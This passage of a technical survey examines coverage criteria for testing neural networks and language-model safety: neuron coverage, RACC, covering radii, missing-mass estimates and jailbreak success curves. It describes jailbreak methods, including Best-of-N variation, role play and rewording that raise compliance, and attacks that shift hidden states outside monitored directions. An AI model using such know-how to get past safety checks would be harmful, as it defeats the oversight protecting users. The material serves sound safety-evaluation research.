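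Ma and colleagues tested five image networks with *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. DeepXplore's neuron coverage was almost the same for ordinary and adversarial images. Their own criteria were more sensitive to the difference. On a small digit network, adding 10,000 adversarial images to 10,000 ordinary ones raised top-1 neuron coverage from 62.2% to 66.2%, and the number of top-1 patterns from 787 to 1,395.

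However, the enlarged suites were twice the size of the originals, and Ma and colleagues did not compare them with suites enlarged by new ordinary images. Suite size therefore complicates the result, as it does in studies of code coverage, and could account for nearly all of the rise in patterns on the two larger networks. There, 5,000 ordinary photographs had already produced 4,999 top-1 patterns, almost one per photograph, and adding 5,000 adversarial photographs brought the total as high as 9,998.

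### Objections from 2018 to 2020

One early objection was that full coverage is too easy to reach. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, notes that a few training inputs can be enough. Odena and Goodfellow cite an earlier result from Sun's team, in which 25 randomly chosen images covered close to 100% of a digit classifier's neurons. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) adds that testers can still find unusual misbehaviour after coverage reaches 100%.

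The DeepXplore results seem to contradict this, since all 10,000 test images together covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the units in three digit-recognition networks. The difference is probably due largely to the threshold, which Pei and colleagues set at 0.75 after rescaling each layer's activations to between 0 and 1. A tester can make full coverage trivial or nearly impossible by changing the threshold.

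A more serious objection is that coverage has little to do with faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a 2020 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues found that deliberately raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and can even correlate negatively with fault detection.

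*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that a better formula would help. Units respond to features that the network learned in training, so a test set that activates most of them may simply share the training set's biases and contain nothing that the training set lacked. If a language model's training data lacked some kind of request, the model may have no units specific to it, and neuron coverage may then fail to show that the tests omit it.

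### Whether layer-wise coverage repairs the fault

Yuan and colleagues accept much of the criticism but attribute the problems to the way the older criteria treat each unit separately. They argue that units in a layer work together, so a criterion should describe the layer's activations as a whole.

In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues used a text network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They compared 17,500 real reviews with two suites made by shuffling the words of 100 reviews, one the same size as the real suite and the other ten times larger. The larger shuffled suite scored highest on most of the older criteria. It raised top-1 neuron coverage by 0.67 percentage points over the training data, while the real reviews raised it by 0.28 points. Layer-wise coverage ranked the suites as the researchers thought it should, with scores of about 1,280 for the real reviews, 133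 for the larger shuffled suite and 11 for the smaller one.

Kim and colleagues reply that this measure is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a unit activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. This conflicts with the principle behind one of Weyuker's axioms, that extra tests should never make a suite less adequate.

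Yuan and colleagues had anticipated the problem and updated the score only when it increased. But this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, the variance is 25, and adding the other two raises it to 62.5. In the opposite order, the score reaches 100 and stays there. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest for the same images and network.

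The measure also has no upper limit, so a tester can't convert it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. In practice, it mostly reflects the last layer, which contributed more than 89% of the total in every case that Kim and colleagues examined.

They also dispute the assumption that a suite built from a few altered inputs must be worse. In a test with 101 mutants of image networks, ordinary images killed 44, while images with small adversarial changes that did not affect the original network's answers killed 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumed ranking can fail. Still, a score that rises when someone shuffles the same 100 reviews again is of little use to a tester who wants to know how many kinds of request a suite contains. Layer-wise coverage may help to compare suites, but it cannot measure what share of anything they cover.

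### Neuron coverage on language models

Most of this research concerned small networks for images. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, applied five of the criteria to four language models: OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. The models range from about 125 million to 27 billion weights, and OPT and Pythia have no safety training. The newest, Gemma 2, dates from 2024, and all four are far less capable than current leading models.

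The researchers began with 1,500 everyday requests. They then made larger suites by adding 500 paraphrases of the everyday requests, 500 plain requests that a model should refuse, or 500 jailbreaks built from such requests. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked them. One pair was "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the capital city of France."

A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an *attention layer*, which combines information from different tokens, and an *MLP layer*, which processes each token's information further. Zhou and colleagues measured activations in both kinds of layer at the last token of the prompt. They wanted a criterion whose score would barely rise when they added paraphrases, rise sharply when they added jailbreaks, and behave similarly across models. The table shows the average rise in the attention layers, relative to the score for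 the original 1,500 prompts.

| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 refusable requests added | 500 jailbreaks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.16% | 6.2% | 15.23% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.50% | 11.3% | 17.37% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.02% | 24.6% | 32.99% |
| TensorFuzz clusters | 24.09% | 23.3% | 45.88% |
| Layer-wise neural coverage | 2.77% | 1.7% | 44.03% |

The number of top-k patterns was nearly a count of prompts, as it had nearly been a count of photographs in 2018, even though Zhou and colleagues used only the single most active unit in each layer. On OPT and Llama 2, the original 1,500 prompts produced 1,500 patterns. Adding 500 prompts makes the suite 33.3% larger, and the number of patterns rose by almost exactly that much for both paraphrases and jailbreaks. The smaller rise for refusable requests, 370 patterns on both OPT and Llama 2, may be because some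 of the 500 requests were duplicates.

The pattern count does not always fail this way. In Llama 2's MLP layers, the original suite produced only 533 patterns, and the count rose by 21% with paraphrases and 91% with jailbreaks. But in Gemma 2's MLP layers, the count again tracked the number of prompts.

Zhou and colleagues judge neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage to be the most effective of the five, because both separated paraphrases from jailbreaks fairly consistently. The researchers also replaced 500 everyday requests with paraphrases or jailbreaks instead of adding to them, which kept the suite at 1,500 prompts so that its size couldn't explain any difference in coverage. In the attention layers, neuron coverage fell by 4.0% on average with paraphrases and rose by 10.7% with jailbreaks. In the MLP layers, however, jailbreaks lowered it by about 0.5% on average, so the conclusion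 depends on which layers a tester chooses.

It is also unclear what the units are responding to. The jailbreaks used special templates and instructions that make them look unlike everyday requests, and no suite contained harmless requests in the same templates. Attention-layer neuron coverage rose most, by 24%, in Pythia, which has no trained refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unusual templates may contribute to the effect in models without safety training. The templates could also explain part of the effect in the other two models.

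### Criteria that need the training data

Zhou and colleagues could not compute several well-known criteria at this scale. *K-multisection coverage* divides each unit's normal range into k sections and counts how many the tests reach, while *boundary coverage* counts activations outside that range. Both require the tester to find the range first by running the model on all its training data. *Surprise coverage* compares each test's activations with those from the training data, which requires even more computation. Other criteria use methods designed for small models to trace causes or decision paths through a network.

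Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 prompts, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data. At that rate, storing the hidden states for all the training data would take about 2.6 million terabytes. A small sample would take less storage, but a rare yet normal activation could then appear to be outside the range. Outside testers also usually lack access to the training data, because most developers do not release it.

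The difficulty with plain neuron coverage is choosing a threshold. Zhou and colleagues set it separately for each model, at 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50, because the models' activations differ so much in size. A higher score on one model than on another is therefore not evidence of more thorough testing.

### Detecting jailbreaks and judging a test suite

Zhou and colleagues also used activations to detect jailbreaks. For each prompt, they counted the active units in the attention layer of every block, which gave 12 counts for OPT. They trained a small classifier on these counts from 2,500 everyday requests and 2,500 jailbreaks. Its average accuracy across three models and six sets of prompts was 93.61%. It also worked fairly well on some kinds of attack absent from its training data, with accuracies of 77% to 100% depending on the model and the attack.

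That is good evidence that activations contain information about what kind of prompt a model has received. But a detector only classifies the prompts it is given, so its success doesn't show that a test suite includes every important kind of prompt. If a tester collected 500 jailbreaks that all used the same template, a detector might recognise every one of them, even though the suite would contain only one kind of attack.

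The coverage score also doesn't indicate how much is missing. The 1,500 everyday requests activated 51% of the units in Llama 2's attention layers, and adding the jailbreaks raised this to about 61%. The remaining 39% may include units that other jailbreaks would activate, units that respond to harmless topics, and units that no text can push above the threshold. The last group is like the unreachable paths Weyuker found in ordinary programs, but a tester has no practical way to identify these units and remove them from the denominator. A new jailbreak might also work through a new combination of units that are already covered.

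A small experiment on generating jailbreaks provides more direct evidence that coverage is linked to faults. The researchers started with five jailbreaks for Llama 2 and had GPT-4 rewrite them over five rounds. One search continued from the rewrites that raised coverage most, and the other from rewrites chosen at random. Each produced 250 prompts. The search guided by coverage had more successful prompts in every round, with 6 against 2 in the first and 32 against 12 in the last.

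Neuron coverage therefore beat random selection here, but Zhou and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it involved one model and five starting prompts. Random selection is also a weak baseline. Comparing neuron coverage with a search guided by a judge model, like Rainbow Teaming, would better test whether measuring unit activations adds anything.

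## Coverage of internal representations

Neuron coverage treats each unit separately, so it misses combinations of activations. A tester can capture these combinations by using the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers it computes for a piece of text at a given layer, as a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Prompts that the model processes in similar ways should have points that lie close together. An embedding model also turns text into points, and it requires no access to the model under test. In both cases, the items to cover are regions of the space or directions through it.

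### Covering by distance

TensorFuzz counts the clusters that tests form, and a count isn't a percentage. To get a denominator, a tester can collect a reference set of prompts, Z, and find the share that lie near a test. For a test suite T, a distance d and a radius r, coverage is

|{z ∈ Z : d(z, x) ≤ r for at least one x in T}| / |Z|.

The smallest r that gives 100% coverage is the *covering radius*. In machine learning, the idea is best known from Sener and Savarese's *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). The paper selects images for people to label so that the largest distance from any image to its nearest selected image is as small as possible.

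The score depends on the radius and the embedding. Suppose a suite has one test, "Name the capital city of France", and the reference set has four prompts. The distances below are invented for two embeddings, one that reflects mainly meaning and one that reflects mainly wording.

| Reference prompt | Distance by meaning | Distance by wording |
|---|---|---|
| What is France's capital? | 0.2 | 0.5 |
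| Nomme la capitale de la France | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Name the capital city of Greece | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Name the longest river in France | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With a radius of 0.35, coverage is 50% using the meaning embedding and 25% using the wording embedding. With a radius of 0.55, it is 75% using either, but the meaning embedding leaves out the question about rivers and the wording embedding leaves out the French translation. With a radius of 0.9, one test covers everything. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) uses a covering radius to judge how well a few explanations represent a larger pool, and repeats its measurements with several embeddings because the results can depend on which one is used.

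Researchers often set the radius from the data. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), which measures how much of the range of human responses a model reproduces, uses the median distance between human responses and their near neighbours. It averages over 50 random choices of reference set because the estimate varies with the sample. Anyone can reproduce a radius chosen this way, but it is unrelated to how far apart two prompts can be before a model treats them differently.

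A theorem supplies such a connection under certain conditions. *Experimental Design for Overparameterized Learning* (2020) summarises it as follows. If each of the m points is within distance δ of a selected point, the average error on the selected points differs from the average on all m points by at most the order of δ + 1/√m. This requires the error to change smoothly with distance. A small change in wording can turn a refusal into compliance, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for safety tests. The evidence is weak even for the task the theorem was designed for. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (2026) cites four studies in which selecting images by coverage did not consistently beat choosing them at random.

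For text, the evidence differs between average scores and individual prompts. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) removed near-duplicate prompts from four benchmarks, using six embedding models, three distance measures and six thresholds. In about 84% of configurations, the ranking of 66 language models stayed very close to the original, so near neighbours are often redundant for comparing models' average scores. But *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering* (2025) paired each question in one exam-style task with its nearest neighbour and found no obvious relationship between the closeness of the two questions and how similarly models performed on them. The second result is more relevant here because the uniformity assumption is about individual prompts, although it comes from a single task.

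### A grid on compressed images

A tester can also divide the space into cells. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, did this for image models with a criterion called Manifold Combination Coverage. They trained a separate network to compress each image into d numbers and divided the range of each number into k sections containing equal shares of the training images. Coverage is the share of the kᵈ possible combinations of sections that the tests reach.

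In one illustration, 45 handwritten digits, each compressed to two numbers, reach 34 of 100 cells. The digits 2 and 6 were left out on purpose. The compression network can run in reverse, so empty cells could be turned into pictures, which showed that these digits were missing. Ordinary text embeddings have no such reverse step.

The criterion had mixed success at finding failures. In digit classifiers, 7% to 8% of tests chosen to raise coverage revealed failures, compared with about 11% of tests chosen at random. In steering networks, 31% to 65% of the tests chosen to raise coverage revealed failures, compared with 16% to 17% of the random tests. However, the steering test images came from different conditions than the training images, which favours any method that selects unfamiliar inputs.

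The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Dividing each of seven dimensions into five sections gives 78,125 cells, so the 10,000 tests that Byun and colleagues allowed could cover at most 13% of them. With 64 dimensions, even splitting each in two would create 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, cells.

### How RACC measures coverage

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, avoid this growth by counting directions, pairs of directions and a small number of clusters. Their "representation-aware coverage criteria" are designed for safety testing of language models, and the calculation has three steps:

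1. Run the model on 100 harmful prompts, the *calibration set*, spread evenly over a benchmark's categories. Record the hidden states in layers 15 to 18.
2. Apply *principal component analysis* in each layer. This finds the direction along which the 100 points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it along which they are next most spread out, and so on. Keep the first 64.
3. Measure how far each test prompt lies along each direction, compute six scores from these positions, and average them over the four layers.

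If h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x and μ is the average hidden state of the calibration set, the prompt's position along direction vⱼ is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ).

*Safety feature coverage* is the share of directions along which at least one test goes beyond a threshold, which Wei and colleagues set at 5:

|{j : fⱼ(x) > 5 for at least one x in T}| / 64.

*Pairwise concept coverage* requires one prompt to go beyond a lower threshold in two directions at once. There are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs, so the score is

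|{(i, j) : i < j, and fᵢ(x) > 2.5 and fⱼ(x) > 2.5 for at least one x in T}| / 2,016.

For *semantic cluster coverage*, an algorithm first sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters according to their 64 positions. The score is the share of clusters that at least one test falls into:

|{m : the centre of cluster m is the nearest centre to at least one x in T}| / 32.

The other three criteria count the directions that are among the two strongest for at least one test, the intensity bands that tests reach along each direction, and the clusters containing a test unusually far from the centre.

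In a small example with three directions, two prompts have positions (6, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 7). The first prompt exceeds 5 in direction 1 and the second exceeds 5 in direction 3, so safety feature coverage is 2/3. Only the first prompt exceeds 2.5 in two directions, which covers one of the three possible pairs, so pairwise coverage is 1/3. If there are four clusters and the prompts fall into different ones, cluster coverage is 2/4.

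RACC has a finite list of items and an automatic membership rule, but it is less clear what the items mean. Wei and colleagues interpret five of the 64 directions as deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. But the directions capture how harmful prompts differ from one another, and do not necessarily separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In one case study, the prompt that raised pairwise coverage most was "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It reads as a reasonable question, yet it activated 24 directions, and therefore 276 pairs.

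### Which prompts raise the score

Wei and colleagues want a coverage score to rise when jailbreaks are added to a test suite, but not when paraphrases or harmless prompts are added. They tested this on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, starting with a base suite of harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and ORBench, and adding equal numbers of prompts of one kind. The table gives the average rise in the six RACC scores and in the five neuron measures that Zhou and colleagues studied.

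| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neuron, SORRY-Bench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Paraphrases | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

On these averages, RACC works as intended, while the neuron measures rise most when harmless prompts are added. That would mislead a safety tester, but the neuron measures were designed to register any kind of variety, and everyday requests differ from harmful ones. Plain neuron coverage was already at about 99% or more for the base suites, so it rose by less than 1% on both benchmarks, and the other four measures produced the increase.

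The individual RACC scores are less convincing. On SORRY-Bench, jailbreaks raised safety feature coverage by 5.01% on average, while ordinary harmful requests raised it by 5.18%. For Vicuna, the ordinary harmful requests raised coverage more than jailbreaks did on four of the six criteria. On ORBench, paraphrases of old requests sometimes raised coverage more than new requests did. For example, paraphrases raised Vicuna's safety feature coverage by 7.07%, compared with 2.25% for new requests.

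A later experiment on Vicuna varied the settings of each criterion. Wei and colleagues write that jailbreaks consistently raised the individual-direction scores more than ordinary requests did, but their figures show the opposite. Across all six criteria, with three settings each on two benchmarks, ordinary requests raised the score more in 29 of 36 comparisons, jailbreaks raised it more in four, and three were ties. With the same threshold, jailbreaks raised Vicuna's safety feature coverage on SORRY-Bench by 4.59% in the main experiment but left it unchanged in this one. The claim that jailbreaks specifically raise RACC scores is therefore weak, at least for Vicuna.

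Fixed thresholds cause another problem, as they do for neuron coverage. Qwen's base suites already scored at least 99% on safety feature coverage and about 100% on pairwise coverage, so more tests could hardly raise either score. Wei and colleagues propose setting the thresholds from the calibration data instead, but report results for this only on Vicuna.

Two other experiments support RACC more strongly. In one, every suite had 100 prompts, drawn from two, five or ten categories of harm. Compared with two categories, the average RACC score was 21% higher with five and 52% higher with ten, while the average neuron coverage score barely changed. Suite size can't explain this result, so RACC appears to measure variety among the kinds of harm it can detect.

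The other experiment used the scores to choose prompts from a pool in which half were paraphrases or harmless. When half the pool had been selected in order of coverage gain, 70% of the prompts chosen by RACC's average were valid on SORRY-Bench and 67% on ORBench. The neuron average gave 25% and 38%, and a random order would give about 50%. RACC also ranked successful attacks earlier in a pool where 70% of attempts had failed. It is therefore useful for sorting a large collection of prompts, whether or not its percentage is a good measure of coverage.

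Checking whether a score rises more for added jailbreaks than for added harmless prompts is also a questionable test of a coverage criterion. A count of successful jailbreaks would pass this test without measuring coverage. The experiment on categories is better evidence because it tests whether the score reflects breadth.

### Attacks outside the known directions

RACC takes its directions from known harmful prompts, so it can overlook a new kind of attack. Suppose an attack shifts a prompt's hidden state by an amount u at right angles to all 64 directions. Then vⱼ · u = 0 for every j, and

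vⱼ · (h(x) + u − μ) = fⱼ(x).

The prompt's position does not change in any direction, so all six scores stay the same, however large the shift. Another weakness of cluster coverage is that it assigns every prompt to the nearest existing cluster, so an entirely new kind of prompt counts as another example of an old one.

A real attack is unlikely to be exactly orthogonal to everything known, and one of RACC's experiments suggests how much of it the method might register. Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two of ORBench's ten categories, then scored 100-prompt suites that each drew on two categories. The average score fell by 10% when one of a suite's categories was missing from the calibration set, and by 25% when both were missing. They correctly present this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. For a tester worried about unfamiliar attacks, it also means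 that a suite can score 25% lower because its prompts cover something new. The experiment changed only the subject of the requests, so a new way of disguising a familiar request might register more or less than a new subject does.

Wei and colleagues argue that safety directions can generalise to unseen prompts without further training, but one of the studies they cite on such directions provides evidence against this. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as *probes*, to separate harmful from harmless prompts using hidden states. The probes were over 98% accurate on familiar collections, but when trained on one collection of harmful prompts they often missed most of the prompts in another. The accuracy of one probe for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.4% to 7.5%.

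The researchers then replaced the harmful content with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so a request about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes classified most of these new prompts as harmful. Paraphrasing the prompts to change their structure restored much of the accuracy, which suggests that the probes had learned typical phrasing more than harm. The experiment shows that hidden states can separate familiar collections almost perfectly without providing a measure of harm that works elsewhere. It doesn't directly test RACC, which uses middle layers and trains no classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts.

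Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their scores inherit any gaps in the benchmarks' categories, and that artificial suites may not reproduce every failure found in real audits. All their models have 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method also requires access to hidden states, which outside testers don't have for most leading commercial models.

### Whether paraphrases are redundant

Zhou et al. and Wei et al. both require that paraphrases add little or nothing to coverage, because otherwise a tester could reach high coverage by rewording one request a thousand times. Language models can produce unlimited paraphrases, and many collections of harmful prompts already contain a lot of repetition.

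But a model may refuse one wording and comply with another. Moshood and colleagues confirmed 19 such cases in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that RACC uses, provides broader evidence on older models. It rewrites 440 requests in 20 ways. Vicuna-7B, one of the models in the RACC experiments, complied with 35% of the originals. Turning the requests into questions lowered that rate by 8 percentage points, while technical terms raised it by 13 points and role play by 19. Technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 points in all eight models that Xie and colleagues tested this way. A criterion that ignored wording completely would give no credit for tests that reveal these differences.

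Zhou and colleagues have a partial answer. They call paraphrases redundant only if they have the same meaning *and* trigger similar responses, so a rewording that turns a refusal into compliance isn't redundant. They checked the responses by hand, but only for harmless requests. Under this condition, a tester must run the prompt and judge the response before knowing whether it counts as a new item, but coverage is supposed to identify what remains untested beforehand. Wei and colleagues leave the condition out of their requirement, which they apply to harmful requests, where wording is most likely to matter.

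Their requirement also conflicts with their aim of rewarding jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks ask for the same thing as a plain request, but in a different form. Even if role play counts as an attack and not a paraphrase, changing an instruction to a question is surely a paraphrase, and it also changed Vicuna's behaviour. If a jailbreak differs from a redundant rewording only in that it works, a criterion needs information about the model's response to reward the jailbreak and ignore the rewording.

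Ignoring paraphrases makes sense when measuring how many subjects a suite covers, but not when measuring how thoroughly it tests refusals. Most rewordings are still uninformative, since the 19 confirmed cases came from 3,672 responses, or about 0.5%. A tester could therefore report coverage of subjects and wordings separately, as a grid does, to show when a suite with many paraphrases misses a subject or when one with many subjects tries each in only one wording.

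## Sampling: estimating the failures not yet seen

The criteria described so far mostly give every item equal weight, so a cell that one user in a million reaches counts as much as one that half of users reach. A tester can instead weight prompts by probability, using a *distribution* that assigns a probability to each prompt that might come next. The distribution could come from a developer's records of real messages or from a program that rewrites prompts at random. Probabilities add up to 1, so the resulting percentage has a denominator even if there are infinitely many possible prompts.

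Suppose 70% of the messages to a museum's chatbot are about opening hours, 29% are about tickets, and the other 1% are spread over thousands of subjects. Two tests, one for each common subject, cover a tiny share of the subjects but 99% of the messages.

### Missing mass

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a tester who draws prompts at random can estimate how much probability belongs to types that have not appeared. This is the *missing mass*, the probability that the next random input belongs to a type not yet observed. I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953. It came out of work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). The *Good–Turing estimate* is

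f₁ / n,

where n is the number of inputs drawn and f₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once. If a tester draws 1,000 random variants of a request and 12 types appear once, the estimated missing mass is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Ecologists call the other 98.8% the *sample coverage*.

Suppose we remove one of the 1,000 variants and check whether its type appears among the other 999. The type will be missing only if the removed variant is one of the 12 that were the only examples of their types. Each of the 1,000 was equally likely to come last, so the last one had about a 1.2% chance of being a new type, and the next one has nearly the same chance. If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ and the expected missing mass is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The first sum exceeds the second by between 0 and 1/n.

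McAllester and Ortiz proved a guarantee in 2003, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, this comes to 16 percentage points, so the tester in the example can be sure only that the missing mass is below about 17%. Guaranteeing an estimate to within one point takes about 257,000 draws. Typical errors are much smaller than the guaranteed limit, which has to hold for every possible distribution. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a proof that the mean squared error for n draws is below 1/n, which puts the typical error for 1,000 draws at about 3 points or less.

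### A type is still a cell

The estimate requires a rule for deciding when two prompts are of the same type, so the problem of dividing prompts into cells remains. For example, "Name the capital city of France" has 67 million possible casings. If every distinct string is a type, 1,000 random casings will almost certainly all differ, and the estimated missing mass is 100%. If the type is the request, all 1,000 belong to one type and the estimate is zero. Each estimate is accurate for its definition of a type, but neither indicates whether the model will answer the next casing correctly.

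Researchers have faced the same choice when applying these methods to language model output. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked models to list mathematical theorems, counting two names as one theorem if both led to the same page on a reference site. They then used a refined version of the estimate to work out how many more theorems each model could name. ChatGPT-4o had named 702 of an estimated 1,189 theorems (59%), and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had named 1,432 of an estimated 1,706 (84%).

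There is no complete list of the requests a person could make. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups outputs by form, so some paraphrases count as separate types. This raises the number of types that appear only once, so the paper treats its estimates of missing mass as upper limits.

### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme brought these methods to software testing from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. In his framework, a test input corresponds to an animal, and its species could be the path it takes through the program. Running a *fuzzer*, a program that generates random test inputs in bulk, corresponds to conducting the survey.

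In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer on a library for reading image files. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths and no crashes. It had reached 447 of those paths only once, so the estimated missing mass was 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million.

He also estimated the number of undiscovered paths using a standard formula from ecology, about f₁² / 2f₂, where f₂ is the number of species that appeared exactly twice. With 70 such paths, the estimate is 447² / 140, or about 1,427. The fuzzer had therefore found about 78% of the paths it could reach, but those paths accounted for 99.9993% of the inputs it was likely to generate, because the undiscovered paths were extremely rare.

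If no input has crashed the program, the estimated missing mass is also an estimated upper limit on the probability that the next input will crash it. This is because a crash would count as a new species, so all crashing inputs are part of the missing mass. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that mutants can also serve as species, which would let a tester estimate how many mutants can be killed.

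Böhme limits these results to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The fuzzer's probabilities should also not change substantially during the run. His fuzzer's did, because it built on inputs that had found new paths, but the estimates still became more accurate as the run continued. The program must also respond the same way each time to the same input, unless the tester treats the program's random choices as part of the input. With a language model, one draw would then be a prompt together with the random choices behind one response.

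*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) adapts the idea to decisions about releasing AI systems. It argues that software testers typically want even coverage of possible inputs, whereas AI developers want to cover the ways people will use a system after release. The standard guarantee also assumes that the tester fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who checks the estimate after every batch and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. The paper develops a bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops.

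### What a thousand clean tests establish

A tester who only wants to know how often a model fails does not need types. If a random prompt fails with probability p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.3% and 1,000 tests, this is

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05.

A model with a failure rate of 0.3% would pass all 1,000 tests only 5% of the time, and a worse model would do so even less often. If a model passes all 1,000, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.3%. After n tests with no failures, the limit is about 3/n.

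Even at a failure rate of 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

To keep the last figure below 5%, a tester needs about 58 clean tests for every try the attacker can make. Ordinary use also involves many tries. A model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will produce a harmful output about once a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

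These calculations assume that every try is a fresh draw from the tested distribution. But an attacker may care about only one request, and an average failure rate does not show how failures are spread across requests. A model with an average failure rate of 0.3% might fail 0.3% of the time on every request, or it might always fail on three requests in every 1,000 and never on the rest. Someone who picks a request at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 95% chance of success against the first model and a 0.3% chance against the second.

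Angell and colleagues estimated a separate failure probability for each prompt. They sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single response, always choosing the most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

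Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so they used *importance sampling*. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful responses more common, then gave each harmful response a weight that corrected for the alteration. If the altered copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a harmful response, that response counts as one hundredth of a failure. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

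The researchers also had another model reword the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the most successful rewording raised the probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate failure probability for one prompt can therefore be far from the probability for a paraphrase of it.

### How success grows with the number of tries

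The best-known measurements of repeated variation are in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024). Hughes, Price and colleagues made small random changes to 159 harmful requests and counted a request as broken once any variant succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the unaltered requests on a single try. The share of requests broken was 41% with 100 variants per request and 78% with 10,000.

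If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a rate of 41% after 100 tries would imply 1 − 0.59¹⁰, or 99.5%, after 1,000. The much slower growth indicates that some requests were far harder to break than others. Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) after N tries roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model's results. The two figures for Claude imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries nearly halves −log(ASR). The curve would then pass through about 62% at 1,000 tries and reach 88% at 100,000. Across models and kinds of input, forecasts from the first 1,000 tries missed the final success rate by 4.6 percentage points on average. The final rates came from 7,200 or 10,000 tries. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

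Individual successes were much less predictable. In tests with spoken requests, no single variation worked on more than 4% of them. Successful audio prompts worked again only about 15% of the time when repeated exactly, compared with about 30% for text prompts. A list of variations that once worked would therefore make a poor coverage criterion, since most of them fail on other requests and often on a second try. The difficulty of each request was more stable across models. For most pairs, the orders in which requests broke had a rank correlation of 0.6 to 0.8.

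*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a power law by assuming that the probability of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When the number of tries, N, is large, the share of requests still unbroken falls in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If 40% are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000.

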